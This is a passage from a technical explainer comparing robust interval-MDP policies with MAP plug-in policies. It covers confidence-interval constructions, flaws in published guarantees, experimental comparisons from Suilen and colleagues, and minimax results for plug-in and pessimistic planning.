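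Intervals also make a robust policy less likely to choose rarely tried actions. On a flat-prior MAP model, an action with 4 successes in 4 trials looks better than one that engineers know succeeds with probability 0.6. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the first action starts at only 0.40, and the union bound lowers that further, so the robust policy keeps the well-tested action. The interval for an untried action covers almost all probabilities, so in the worst case the action almost certainly leads to the worst successor state.

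The next table compares the methods on the shortcut. The overall error rate of 0.01 is divided between the two unknown transitions, one into the trap and one to the goal. The last three rows show constructions by Suilen and colleagues. As before, 0.0001 replaces any lower bound of zero.

| Method | Trap interval, 1 trap in 20 trials | Worst-case success | Trap interval, 100 traps in 2,000 trials | Worst-case success |
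|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, centred on the frequency | [0.0001, 0.437] | 0.563 | [0.011, 0.089] | 0.911 |
| Wilson, with correction | [0.001, 0.380] | 0.620 | [0.038, 0.066] | 0.934 |
| Clopper–Pearson | [0.0001, 0.344] | 0.656 | [0.037, 0.065] | 0.935 |
| Hoeffding, centred on MAP with $\alpha_i=10$ | [0.0001, 0.650] | 0.350 | [0.015, 0.093] | 0.907 |
| Linearly updating | [0.033, 0.367] | 0.633 | [0.050, 0.055] | 0.945 |
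| Adapted UCRL2 | [0.0001, 1] | 0 | [0.0001, 0.588] | 0.412 |

After 20 trials, the robust policy takes the detour under every method. After 2,000 trials, the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and linearly updating intervals are narrow enough that the shortcut is better than the detour even in the worst case, while the other three are still too wide. In version A, where the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.95, all six predictions are lower bounds for these counts, but the methods differ in how reliably they produce lower bounds.

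### A wrong formula and a shifted centre

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* uses Hoeffding intervals, which it calls PAC ("probably approximately correct") intervals. The formula that Suilen and colleagues first published divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions. The union bound requires dividing the error rate by that number instead, which makes the intervals wider for larger models. For 20 trials, an overall error rate of 0.01 and 1,450 transitions, as in their Grid World, the correct calculation gives $h=0.561$. Dividing the width gives about 0.00025, which is so narrow that the interval would almost never contain the true probability. Version 4 of the paper corrects the formula and notes the error in a footnote.

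Version 4 still centres the intervals on the MAP estimate, and the experiments use a prior with every $\alpha_i=10$. This leaves a gap in the guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency, but a strong prior can move the MAP estimate well away from that frequency. With two successors, this shift takes up part of the interval's margin but never all of it at the error rate in the table, while with more successors it can take up the whole margin.

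Suppose an action has four possible successors, and one of them, a trap, has probability 0.9. These are the only unknown transitions in the model, so a nominal confidence of 99% for the whole model gives each interval an error rate of 0.0025. If the robot falls into the trap in 36 of 40 trials, the MAP estimate is 45/76, or 0.592, and $h$ is 0.289. The interval then ends at 0.881 and excludes the true probability, even though the observed frequency equals it. The interval includes 0.9 only if the robot falls into the trap at least 38 times, which happens in about 22% of datasets. When the whole interval lies below the trap's true probability, the worst-case value can be higher than the true value.

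In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer and colleagues avoid both problems by centring the calculation on the observed frequencies and dividing the error rate among the unknown transitions. They state that the interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least $1-\gamma$, and that any policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its performance with the same confidence.

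A smaller problem is their choice of the Wilson interval, which relies on a normal approximation that is poor for rare outcomes and small error rates. With 20 trials and $\gamma_P=0.005$, a single occurrence gives a lower bound slightly above 0.0014. If the true probability is 0.0014, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 2.8%, so the interval misses the true probability more than five times as often as it should. This is harmless when the rare outcome is a trap, but not when it is a win. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem, and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* lists it as a suitable choice. The guarantee holds as stated if we use Clopper–Pearson intervals, divide the error rate, and run independent trials whose number is fixed in advance.

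### Linearly updating intervals

The main method in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* has a different origin. A MAP estimate with a prior worth $n_0$ imaginary trials is a weighted average of an initial guess and the observed frequency. Suilen and colleagues start with a range of initial guesses and a range of prior strengths, and update both ends of the interval:

$$\ell_i'=\frac{n\,\ell_i+k_i}{n+N},\qquad u_i'=\frac{n\,u_i+k_i}{n+N}.$$

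The strength $n$ is the number of imaginary trials, which lies between a smaller value $\underline n$ and a larger value $\overline n$. In the experiments, every unknown transition starts with the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] and strengths of 5 and 10. If the new frequencies are compatible with the current bounds, the rule uses the larger strength to update them. After 1 trap in 20 trials, the new bounds are $(10\times0.0001+1)/30=0.033$ and $(10\times0.9999+1)/30=0.367$. Both strengths then increase by the number of trials, to 25 and 30.

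A prior-data conflict occurs when a new frequency lies outside the current interval. If any frequency for an action is below its lower bound, the rule uses the smaller strength for all of that action's lower bounds. Likewise, if any frequency is above its upper bound, the rule uses the smaller strength for all of the upper bounds. The smaller strength gives the new data more weight. Suppose the robot falls into the trap in 6 of the next 10 trials. The frequency of 0.6 is far above the old upper bound of 0.367, and the new interval, calculated with a strength of 25, is [0.195, 0.433]. Because the upper bound can move outside the old interval, the method can recover from an unlucky start or follow a change in the environment. Suilen and colleagues can cap the strengths to keep this ability after many trials.

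If the environment does not change, these intervals converge to the true probabilities, but they may not contain those probabilities along the way. Without conflicts, the interval's width shrinks as $1/N$, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the error it should allow for.

Suppose the true trap probability is 0.05 and the program processes 2,000 trials in a single update. The interval contains 0.05 only if the robot fell into the trap between 91 and 100 times, which happens in about 36% of datasets. In about 16% of datasets, the upper bound is below 0.05 and the predicted success rate is too high, although almost always by less than one percentage point. In the rest, the whole interval is above 0.05 and the prediction is cautious. A linearly updating interval is a sensible range of estimates, but the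 lower-bound argument applies to it only when the interval contains the true probability. Schnitzer and colleagues note that such methods in general lack formal inclusion guarantees, and use them to find policies but not to certify those policies.

### The adapted UCRL2 intervals

UCRL2 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. It explores by planning for the best model in a set around the estimate. Suilen and colleagues borrowed the set but planned for its worst model. In the original algorithm, the absolute differences between a candidate distribution and the estimated one may add up to at most

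$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,|S|\,\ln(2|A|t/\gamma)}{\max(1,N)}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $t$ is the number of steps so far. Suilen and colleagues allow each single probability to differ from its MAP estimate by this whole amount.

The resulting intervals are very wide. The table assumes three states, two actions and one step per trial, and even after 2,000 trials the trap interval extends to 0.588. However, with the settings in the experiments, the intervals are wide enough that centring them on the MAP estimate does not exclude a true distribution that the original set would have included. Each probability in a distribution from the original set differs from its estimate by at most half the allowed sum, and the other half is larger than any shift the prior can cause.

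### Recomputing the intervals as data arrive

Engineers who use interval MDPs usually collect some data, compute the worst-case value and, if it is too low, collect more data and recompute. Kueffner and colleagues show that this routine can invalidate the lower-bound guarantee, and they find the error in most earlier work on the statistical verification of MDPs with intervals.

An interval with a 1% error rate misses the truth in at most 1% of datasets of a size fixed in advance. If the engineers compute a new interval with the same 1% error rate after every batch, they get many chances to be wrong, and stopping when the result looks good favours the wrong intervals. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". Their example is an MDP with a single unknown probability. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency will, with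 probability one, differ from the true probability by more than any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt t$ infinitely often, where $t$ is the number of trials. Someone who can keep sampling is therefore certain to have chances to stop at an interval that excludes the truth.

One fix is to divide the error rate among all future updates, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The sum never exceeds the total, so the union bound still applies, but the intervals become wider. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals built to be correct at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. They exploit the fact that successive estimates share most of their data. The resulting program needed, on average, 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

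The anytime method of Suilen and colleagues recomputes its intervals repeatedly and lets the user stop at any moment. With Hoeffding intervals, the guarantee when the user stops therefore requires one of these repairs, as well as a correctly divided error rate and a suitable centre.

### Independence between state-action pairs

The inner step of robust value iteration finds the worst distribution for one state-action pair at a time. This works because the set of candidate MDPs contains every combination of candidate distributions across pairs. Researchers call such a set $(s,a)$-rectangular.

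Real probabilities often depend on a common cause, and the lower bound still holds when they do. Suppose a robot has to pass two gates, and the wind helps it through one and hinders it at the other. It passes the first gate with probability $\theta$ and the second with probability $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of passing both is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is never below 0.24. An interval MDP treats the gates separately, sets both probabilities to 0.4, and predicts $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. No wind condition makes the probability that low, but 0.16 is still a valid lower bound because the rectangular set contains every realistic combination, and the extra combinations can only lower the minimum.

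Planning with only the realistic combinations would give a tighter bound, but Schnitzer and colleagues note that finding a robust policy for such coupled sets is NP-hard in general. Their example is a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The success probability at each position is a known combination of the two unknown reliabilities, so data from one position also help estimate the others. They use these relations to rule out impossible combinations, then enclose the rest in larger sets for which a program can find a robust policy efficiently. The guarantee still holds because the larger sets include every combination that was not ruled out.

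When several transitions have the same unknown probability, engineers can pool their counts. In the Chain Problem, someone who knows that an action has the same success probability in every state could estimate it from the trials in all states. The interval becomes narrower because it uses more data and because the error rate has to cover fewer unknown probabilities.

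## What experiments found when MAP and interval models were compared

An interval model gives lower bounds when its intervals contain the true probabilities, but several commonly used intervals can miss them. Suilen and colleagues compared a MAP model with three interval models in six simulated environments, using up to a million trajectories in each. The MAP model usually led to good policies, but its predictions were the most likely to be overoptimistic.

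### How the comparison worked

All four methods are given the possible transitions and must learn their probabilities. The MAP model uses a prior with every $\alpha_i=10$. The three interval models use linearly updating intervals with initial strengths of 5 and 10, Hoeffding intervals, and adapted UCRL2 intervals. The last two use an error rate of 0.01.

Without a prior, the program would need a fallback for untried actions. Suilen (2025), in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gives the options of treating all successors as equally likely or assuming that the action leaves the agent in its current state forever. The first can make an untried action look attractive, while the second makes it useless for reaching a goal. A prior with every $\alpha_i=10$ has the same effect as the first option until data arrive.

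Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the program computes a policy from the current model, and its performance and estimation error are recorded. The program then collects more trajectories, following the policy that would be best if the uncertain probabilities were as favourable as the model allows, until the count for some action or transition has doubled. Suilen and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times and plotted the results with 95% confidence intervals.

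| Environment | Task | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Pass another aircraft without a collision | Own manoeuvres succeed with probability 0.8; the other aircraft moves at random |
| Bandit | Find the best of 99 actions | Success rates of 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 |
| Betting Game, favourable | Finish with as many coins as possible | Each bet wins with probability 0.8 |
| Betting Game, unfavourable | Finish with as many coins as possible | Each bet wins with probability 0.2 |
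| Chain | Reach the end of 30 states in few steps | Three actions move forward with probability 0.95, 0.5 or 0.05, and otherwise return to the start |
| Grid | Cross a 10 × 10 grid without entering a trap | The robot moves as intended with probability 0.55 |

### Which methods found good policies

Linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy in every environment. Hoeffding intervals did about as well in Chain and Grid. MAP typically performed between these two, and the adapted UCRL2 method was the slowest. Suilen and colleagues attribute this to UCRL2's broad exploration, but its very wide intervals would also delay a robust policy.

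The favourable Betting Game shows how much evidence each method needs. The agent starts with 10 coins and has six chances to bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 coins, winning or losing the amount it bets. In the last round, a bet is worth making if its probability of winning is above 0.5. Suppose the agent has won 80% of its trials of one bet, and the program processes them all at once. With linearly updating intervals, the lower bound is still below 0.5 after 15 trials but above it after 20. With Hoeffding intervals, the lower bound takes about 100 trials to rise above 0.5 if the program divides the error rate among all 1,502 transitions in the game. The MAP estimate is above 0.5 as soon as the agent has won more often than it has lost.

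In Chain, the performance of robust policies fell around the fifth trajectory with linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals, and around the thousandth with UCRL2. The first two methods needed about 100 trajectories to recover and find the optimal policy, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Suilen and colleagues suspect that bad estimates for states near the end of the chain caused the drops.

A calculation supports this explanation. An agent that takes the best action in every state needs about 68.5 steps on average. Taking the worst action in the first state raises the average to about 148. Taking the worst action in the last state before the goal instead raises the average to about 1,300, because most attempts send the agent all the way back. Taking the worst action in both of the last two states raises the average to about 24,400.

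MAP was less sensitive to such mistakes. One possible reason is that a robust policy can choose a mediocre action with many trials over a good one with few. Suppose the best action has succeeded in 2 of 2 trials and the middle one in 10 of 20. The lower bounds of the linearly updating intervals are 0.29 for the best action and 0.33 for the middle one, so the robust policy chooses the middle action. The MAP estimates are 0.55 and 0.50, so the plug-in policy chooses the best one.

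### Why MAP lost money in the unfavourable game

In the unfavourable Betting Game, the best policy is never to bet and to keep the 10 coins. All three interval methods led to this policy throughout. Only MAP led to worse policies, and it needed almost 10,000 trajectories to recover.

The mistake can start with a single lucky bet. Before any data arrive, the MAP model gives every bet a winning probability of 0.5, so betting looks as good as not betting. One win in one trial raises the estimate to 10/19, or about 0.526, and the plug-in policy then bets. The program estimates the winning probability separately for every state and stake, so a lucky win has many chances to occur. If the agent tries each of the four possible stakes once in a given state, the probability that at least one wins is $1-0.8^4$, or about 0.59.

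The next table shows how quickly further trials correct the mistake.

| Trials of each stake | A given stake has won more often than it has lost | At least one of the four has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

Ten trials per stake would almost remove the problem in a single state. But the game has 300 states, and each trajectory contains only six bets. Some states are also hard to reach. An agent that needs three wins in a row to reach a state gets there in only 8 of every 1,000 attempts. Lucky estimates in such states can persist for a long time, and they make the earlier bets that lead there look better. This is probably why recovery took thousands of trajectories.

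A weaker prior would not have prevented the bad bets. With any symmetric prior, the estimate for a bet is above 0.5 exactly when the agent has won it more often than lost it. In the last round, a flat prior therefore leads to the same decision as a stronger one about whether to repeat a bet.

The strength of the prior changes the prediction. Suppose a policy stakes all 10 coins on the first bet and then stops. It has a 0.2 probability of winning and ending with 20 coins, so its performance is $0.2\times20=4$. After one win in one trial, the MAP model with $\alpha_i=10$ predicts 10.5 coins, an overestimate of 6.5. Most of this comes from the prior, because the average prediction after one trial, over wins and losses, is 9.7. A flat-prior model would be right on average, but after a win it would predict 20 coins, an overestimate of 16.

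The interval methods succeeded here because a robust policy does not bet until the lower bound on the probability of winning is above 0.5. Not betting is therefore the default, which is optimal in this game. The result is little evidence of how well these methods learn, since their policy was already optimal before they had any data. In the favourable game, the same default leaves the agent with 10 coins until it has enough evidence to bet.

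The results of the unfavourable game also suggest that the mistake in the Hoeffding formula in the first published version of the paper was only in the printed formula, and that the program used wider intervals. The printed formula divided the width of each interval by the number of transitions. With more than a thousand unknown transitions, each interval would extend only about 0.001 on either side of the estimate. After one lucky win, the lower bound would then be above 0.5, and the Hoeffding method would have bet almost as readily as MAP, which it did not do.

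### Where the predictions were too high

Suilen and colleagues describe MAP as particularly susceptible to positive estimation errors, and the interval methods as generally conservative, with some exceptions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Supplementary Material)* (Suilen, Simão et al., 2022) plots the performance and error for every environment. The plot scales show the approximate extremes, but each scale covers all four methods together.

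| Environment | Scale for performance | Scale for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.14 to 0.26 | −0.25 to 0 |
| Bandit | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| Betting Game, favourable | 10 to 40 | −17.5 to 0 |
| Betting Game, unfavourable | 4 to 10 | 0 to 7 |
| Chain | −70,000 to 0 | −10,000 to 60,000 |
| Grid | 0 to 0.35 | −0.35 to 0 |

In the unfavourable game, the interval methods led to a policy that never bets. Its value is 10 coins on any model, so their estimation error was zero, and the clearly positive errors in this game must come from MAP. The calculated overestimate of 6.5 for a lucky 10-coin bet is close to the top of the scale.

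The errors in this game are positive because the uniform prior overstates the chance of winning, but in the favourable game the prior understates it. If the agent wins 8 of 10 trials there, the MAP estimate is 17/28, or 0.61, and a 10-coin bet appears to gain 2.1 coins on average instead of 6. The Grid prior similarly understates the robot's control over its movements, and the errors there also have no visible positive range. The Aircraft prior probably understates the agent's control over its own manoeuvres too.

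In Bandit, the prior gives each untried action a success rate of 0.5, which is too high for 49 of the 99 actions and too low for another 49. Bandit's errors lie on both sides of zero. Since the scales for Aircraft, Grid and the favourable game end at zero, any sizeable exceptions among the interval methods must be in Bandit or Chain.

Chain is hard to interpret because its costs appear as negative numbers in the performance plot. Its large positive errors are overoptimistic if the error plot uses the same convention, but cautious if it uses ordinary costs. For MAP, at least, the prior should make the predicted cost too high. If the best action succeeded in exactly 95 of 100 trials in each state, the model would predict a cost of about 320, when the true cost is 68.5. After 1,000 trials per state with the same success rate, it would still predict about 80.

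The plots are therefore consistent with the idea that MAP's positive errors appear mainly where the prior makes the true process look better than it is. But they cover only one MAP prior, so they can't show how much selection contributes to these errors. Suilen and colleagues do vary the prior strengths of the linearly updating intervals in Grid, from 5 and 15 to 40 and 50, and find little difference in performance.

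The results also depend on the choice of environments. In five of the six, the best actions succeed more often than a uniform prior suggests, so the prior makes MAP's predictions more cautious. Without this effect, a flat-prior MAP model could have produced more positive errors in the same environments.

### Each method collected its own data

Each of the four methods used its current model to decide where to explore, so they learned from different trajectories. A difference in performance may therefore come from better estimates or better data.

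An interval model supports two policies, a cautious one to report and an optimistic one for exploration. A MAP model gives only one, the plug-in policy, because its best and worst cases are the same. This puts MAP at a disadvantage, since the plug-in policy does not specifically favor actions about which little is known.

Suppose the agent first tries a one-coin bet in the last round of the favourable game and wins. The MAP estimate for this bet rises above 0.5, while the estimate for the untried 10-coin bet stays at 0.5. The plug-in policy keeps betting one coin, and further wins reinforce this choice, although the larger bet has ten times the expected gain. With linearly updating intervals, the upper bound for the 10-coin bet is still 0.9999, so the optimistic policy tries it.

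A similar problem arises if the 10-coin bet loses its first trial. The bet's MAP estimate falls to 9/19, so the plug-in policy avoids it. The upper bound of the linearly updating interval is still about 0.83, so the optimistic policy will try the bet again.

In Bandit, the plug-in policy can settle on a mediocre action. For an action with a true success rate of 0.7, the probability that failures never outnumber successes is $1-0.3/0.7$, or about 0.57. In that case the action's estimate never falls below 0.5, so an agent that keeps its current action in a tie never tries any of the untried actions, even though one of them succeeds 99% of the time.

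These failures concern exploration, since a MAP model would identify the best action given enough trials of every action. The speed advantage of linearly updating intervals is therefore evidence for the whole learning procedure, including its exploration policy. To compare the models alone, an experimenter could give all four methods the same trajectories.

Exploration also affects the estimation errors. If MAP had received trajectories from an optimistic policy, its data would have included more trials of doubtful bets, and it might have stopped overvaluing them sooner. The interval methods, however, did not need better data to avoid betting in the unfavourable game.

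The plotted average errors also do not show how often the prediction was too high, which matters to an engineer who needs a lower bound. The average can be below zero even when many predictions are too high. If 60 runs have an error of −0.10 and 40 have an error of +0.05, the average is −0.04, but the prediction is too high in 40% of runs. The share of runs with a positive error would test the intervals more directly.

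The measure of model error is biased against wide intervals, even those that contain the true probability. For an interval, Suilen and colleagues measure the distance from the true probability to the farther end. For MAP, they measure the distance to the single estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has an error of 0.2, while a MAP estimate of 0.6 has an error of only 0.1.

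### What happened when the environment changed

Suilen and colleagues also tested what happens when the true probabilities change during learning. In Chain, they swapped the probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, so that the best action became the worst and vice versa. They left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee assumes fixed probabilities.

This test limited how much weight a method could give to old data. The linearly updating intervals had maximum strengths of 20 and 30, or 200 and 300, or no limit. MAP and UCRL2 had similar limits on their priors. Exploration also became partly random. The agent took the optimistic policy's action with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose one of the other actions.

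The limit matters because old data can outweigh new data for a long time. Suppose an action has succeeded in 95% of 10,000 trials, and its true success rate then falls to 5%. Without a limit, the agent needs about as many new trials as old ones, 10,000, before its estimated success rate falls below 0.5. With a maximum strength of 20 for conflicting data, a single batch of just over 20 new trials is enough to lower an interval end from 0.95 to below 0.5.

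Linearly updating intervals were the only method that found optimal policies both before and after the change in Chain. They adapted faster when the limit on old data was lower, but that limit can't be the whole explanation, since MAP and UCRL2 had one too. New data can move a MAP estimate, but it has no width, whereas a linearly updating interval can widen when new data contradict it. This probably also helped, because a wider interval encourages the optimistic policy to explore again.

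Suilen and colleagues also repeated the test without random exploration and found that the agent needed some randomness, especially in Chain. They ran both versions on the Betting Game as well, which they changed from favourable to unfavourable.

Limiting the weight of old data helps a program adapt to change, but it also makes the program converge more slowly when nothing changes. In his 2025 thesis, Suilen presents adaptation to changing environments as the method's central contribution. The test supports this narrower claim better than a claim of general superiority over MAP, at least for the kind of sudden change in Chain.

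### Learning from several environments at once

Schnitzer and colleagues study a different problem, in which the probabilities depend on conditions that vary between environments, such as the wind a drone faces on different days. Their comparison includes MAP estimation with $\alpha_i=1$, but they combine models from many sampled environments, which changes what a MAP model does.

The experiments use up to 600 sampled environments per benchmark, half for learning a policy and half for checking it, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. A model is learned for each training environment, and the models are merged to obtain a single robust policy. The merged interval for a transition runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. A MAP estimate is a single number, so merging several gives an interval from the smallest estimate to the largest.

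This can turn an overoptimistic method into a very cautious one. Suppose the robot's shortcut has a trap probability of 0.05 in all 300 training environments, and the engineers run 20 trials in each. With a flat prior, the MAP estimate is the observed frequency. In about 99% of cases, the robot will fall into the trap at least four times in one or more environments, so the merged interval will reach at least 0.20. The worst-case success rate is then at most 0.80, and the robust policy takes the detour. A plug-in policy based on a single environment would take the shortcut if the robot fell into the trap at most once in that environment's 20 trials.

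The environments in this example are identical, so the extra width comes from sampling noise. With more trials per environment, the noise shrinks and the merged interval mainly reflects real differences between environments. Results for merged MAP models are therefore weak evidence about a plug-in policy computed on a single MAP model.

On each benchmark, Schnitzer and colleagues compare the best policy's true performance in the worst sampled environment with a bound from Wilson intervals.

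| Benchmark | Objective | True worst performance | Predicted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | maximise | 0.7110 | 0.7100 |
| Aircraft | maximise | 0.5949 | 0.5900 |
| Firewire protocol | minimise | 0.1946 | 0.1967 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | maximise | 0.7854 | 0.7767 |
| Betting Game | maximise | 30.78 | 30.65 |
| Chain | minimise | 127.2 | 128.0 |

Every prediction errs on the side of caution, by at most about 1.1% of the true value. These close bounds required a lot of data, and the program also used known relations between transitions to pool their counts. The table includes only the best policy for each benchmark, so it does not rank the learning methods. Schnitzer and colleagues refer readers to the 2022 study for a detailed comparison of interval learning methods.

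## What conservatism costs and when a point estimate does better

If an interval MDP contains the true process, a robust policy's predicted value is a lower bound on its performance. The argument for this only relates each policy's performance to its own prediction, so a robust policy can have a reliable prediction and still perform worse than a plug-in policy.

### The robust policy never takes the shortcut

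Suppose the engineers in the shortcut example use a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound. If the robot never falls into the trap in 20 trials, the upper bound $q$ on the trap probability solves $(1-q)^{20}=0.05$, which gives $q=0.139$. The shortcut's worst-case success probability is therefore 0.861, and any falls during the trials would lower it. The detour succeeds with probability 0.93, so the robust policy takes the detour whatever the 20 trials show.

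| | Best achievable | Flat-prior MAP policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (shortcut succeeds with 0.95) | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Version B (shortcut succeeds with 0.85) | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.930 |

The robust prediction is exactly right in both versions because the engineers know the detour's success rate. In version A, the MAP prediction is 0.018 too high on average, but the MAP policy still reaches the goal more often than the robust one, so a conservative prediction does not imply a better policy. In version B, the robust policy reaches the goal more often, by almost the same margin. Engineers who thought the two versions equally likely would have no reason to prefer either method for its average performance.

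With the robust method, the engineers could have skipped the 20 trials, since no outcome would have changed the route. They would need at least 42 trials without a fall into the trap before the robust policy took the shortcut. In version A, where the robot sometimes falls into the trap, they would need about 450 trials for the robust policy to take the shortcut in half of all datasets.

### When every action has the same amount of data

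The case for the plug-in policy relies on results for engineers who can try every action in every state equally often. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. The engineers know the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. They draw $N$ next states for each state-action pair, use the observed frequencies as probabilities, and plan on the resulting MDP. This MDP is the MAP model under a flat prior, so planning on it gives a plug-in policy.

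A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value in every state. For $\gamma\ge 1/2$ and $\varepsilon$ up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, the plug-in policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{c\,\gamma\,\log\!\big(c\,|S||A|/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Halving the regret takes four times as much data. Doubling the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes about eight times as much for the same $\varepsilon$. But the largest possible value doubles too, so the same percentage error takes only about twice as much.

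The rate is minimax optimal, so up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee the same accuracy on every MDP with fewer samples. Agarwal and colleagues claim this only for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. The tutorial slides *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Chen and Chi, 2023) extend the claim to the theorem's whole range.

The plug-in policy can be good even when the learned probabilities are poor. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives about 1,000 samples per state-action pair, times the constant and the logarithm. If an action can lead to any of a million states, a few thousand samples leave almost all of its estimated probabilities at zero. But the planner only compares the average values of the next states, and a few thousand samples can estimate one average well.

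The proof is difficult because the values being averaged come from the same samples as the frequencies. Agarwal and colleagues solve this with an auxiliary MDP in which the process never leaves one chosen state after reaching it. The values in this MDP don't depend on the samples from that state, so ordinary statistical bounds apply. Their theorem concerns performance, and they note that the chosen policy's value on the model is a biased estimate of its true value.

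A strong prior could ruin the result when data are this sparse. With $\alpha_i=10$ and 10,000 possible successors, the prior counts as 90,000 imaginary trials of each action, far more than 1,000 real ones, so almost all actions would look alike in the MAP model.

Agarwal and colleagues' result applies only from about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ samples per state-action pair, or 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, lowered this threshold to about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For discounted rewards, however, they prove this only for two modified methods. One adds small random amounts to the rewards so that the best policy on the model stands out clearly from the others, and the other computes an approximately optimal policy. They prove that the plain plug-in policy is minimax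 optimal at every level of accuracy only for tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$. If the transition probabilities can differ at each step, such tasks need about $|S||A|H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total.

Equal data can also make robust and plug-in policies identical. Suppose an agent chooses once among actions with the same number of trials. An action's observed success rate and its Clopper–Pearson lower bound both rise with its number of successes, so both policies choose the same action, though their predicted success rates differ. Over several steps, the policies can still choose different actions, because the width of an interval matters more where the possible next states differ widely in value.

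### When some actions have little data

Records from a working system rarely cover all actions equally. A hospital, for example, has many records of its usual treatment and few of the alternatives. In the earlier example with ten rarely tried actions and a better, well-tested one, the plug-in policy usually chose one of the ten, while a robust policy chose the better action.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give bounds that show how uneven data affect each method. Let $e(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities for one pair, and let rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. For the plug-in policy they prove

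$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}e(s,a).$$

A cautious rule replaces the current policy with a robust one only if the robust policy's worst-case value exceeds the current policy's best-case value. Its regret bound has the same leading factor as the plug-in policy's bound, but it replaces the largest error anywhere with the sum of the average errors along the optimal policy's path and the current policy's path. If the error limit is 0.01 on both paths and 1 for some neglected action elsewhere, the cautious rule's bound is 50 times smaller. Both bounds are upper limits, so the plug-in policy may have much less regret than its bound.

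The penalties of Jin and colleagues have a similar effect, and for a single choice the argument takes one line. Let $\hat\mu_a$ be the estimated value of action $a$, $\mu_a$ its true value and $b_a$ a margin at least as large as the error. A pessimistic planner picks the action $\hat a$ with the largest $\hat\mu_a-b_a$. If $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{\hat a}\;\le\;\mu_{a^*}-(\hat\mu_{\hat a}-b_{\hat a})\;\le\;\mu_{a^*}-(\hat\mu_{a^*}-b_{a^*})\;\le\;2b_{a^*}.$$

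The regret is at most twice the best action's margin, however little data there is on the other actions. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) attribute this inequality to Buckman and colleagues but suspect that researchers knew it earlier.

### Optimism is just as good in the worst case

The same paper by Xiao and colleagues challenges the idea that pessimism is the optimal response to fixed data. It studies batch bandits, where an agent chooses once among $k$ actions using an existing record. The record contains $n_a$ independent trials of each action $a$, the true mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance 1. The planner picks the action with the largest

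$$\hat\mu_a+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the plug-in choice. A negative $\alpha$ penalises rarely tried actions, and a positive $\alpha$ favours them.

Xiao and colleagues prove that every choice of $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ has a worst-case regret of at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\min_a n_a}}$$

for a suitable $\delta$ that depends on the counts. They also prove that no method can improve on the order of $1/\sqrt{\min_a n_a}$ in the worst case. Pessimistic, plug-in and even optimistic planners are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tried action could be slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, and no method can reliably tell which from the data.

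Reversing the earlier example shows how pessimism fails. Suppose the ten rarely tried actions each succeed with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the well-tested one still succeeds with probability 0.6. With four trials each, at least one of the ten almost certainly succeeds three or four times, so the plug-in policy picks one of them and succeeds with probability about 0.7. Even four successes in four trials give a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 0.47, so the robust policy picks the well-tested action and succeeds with probability 0.6.

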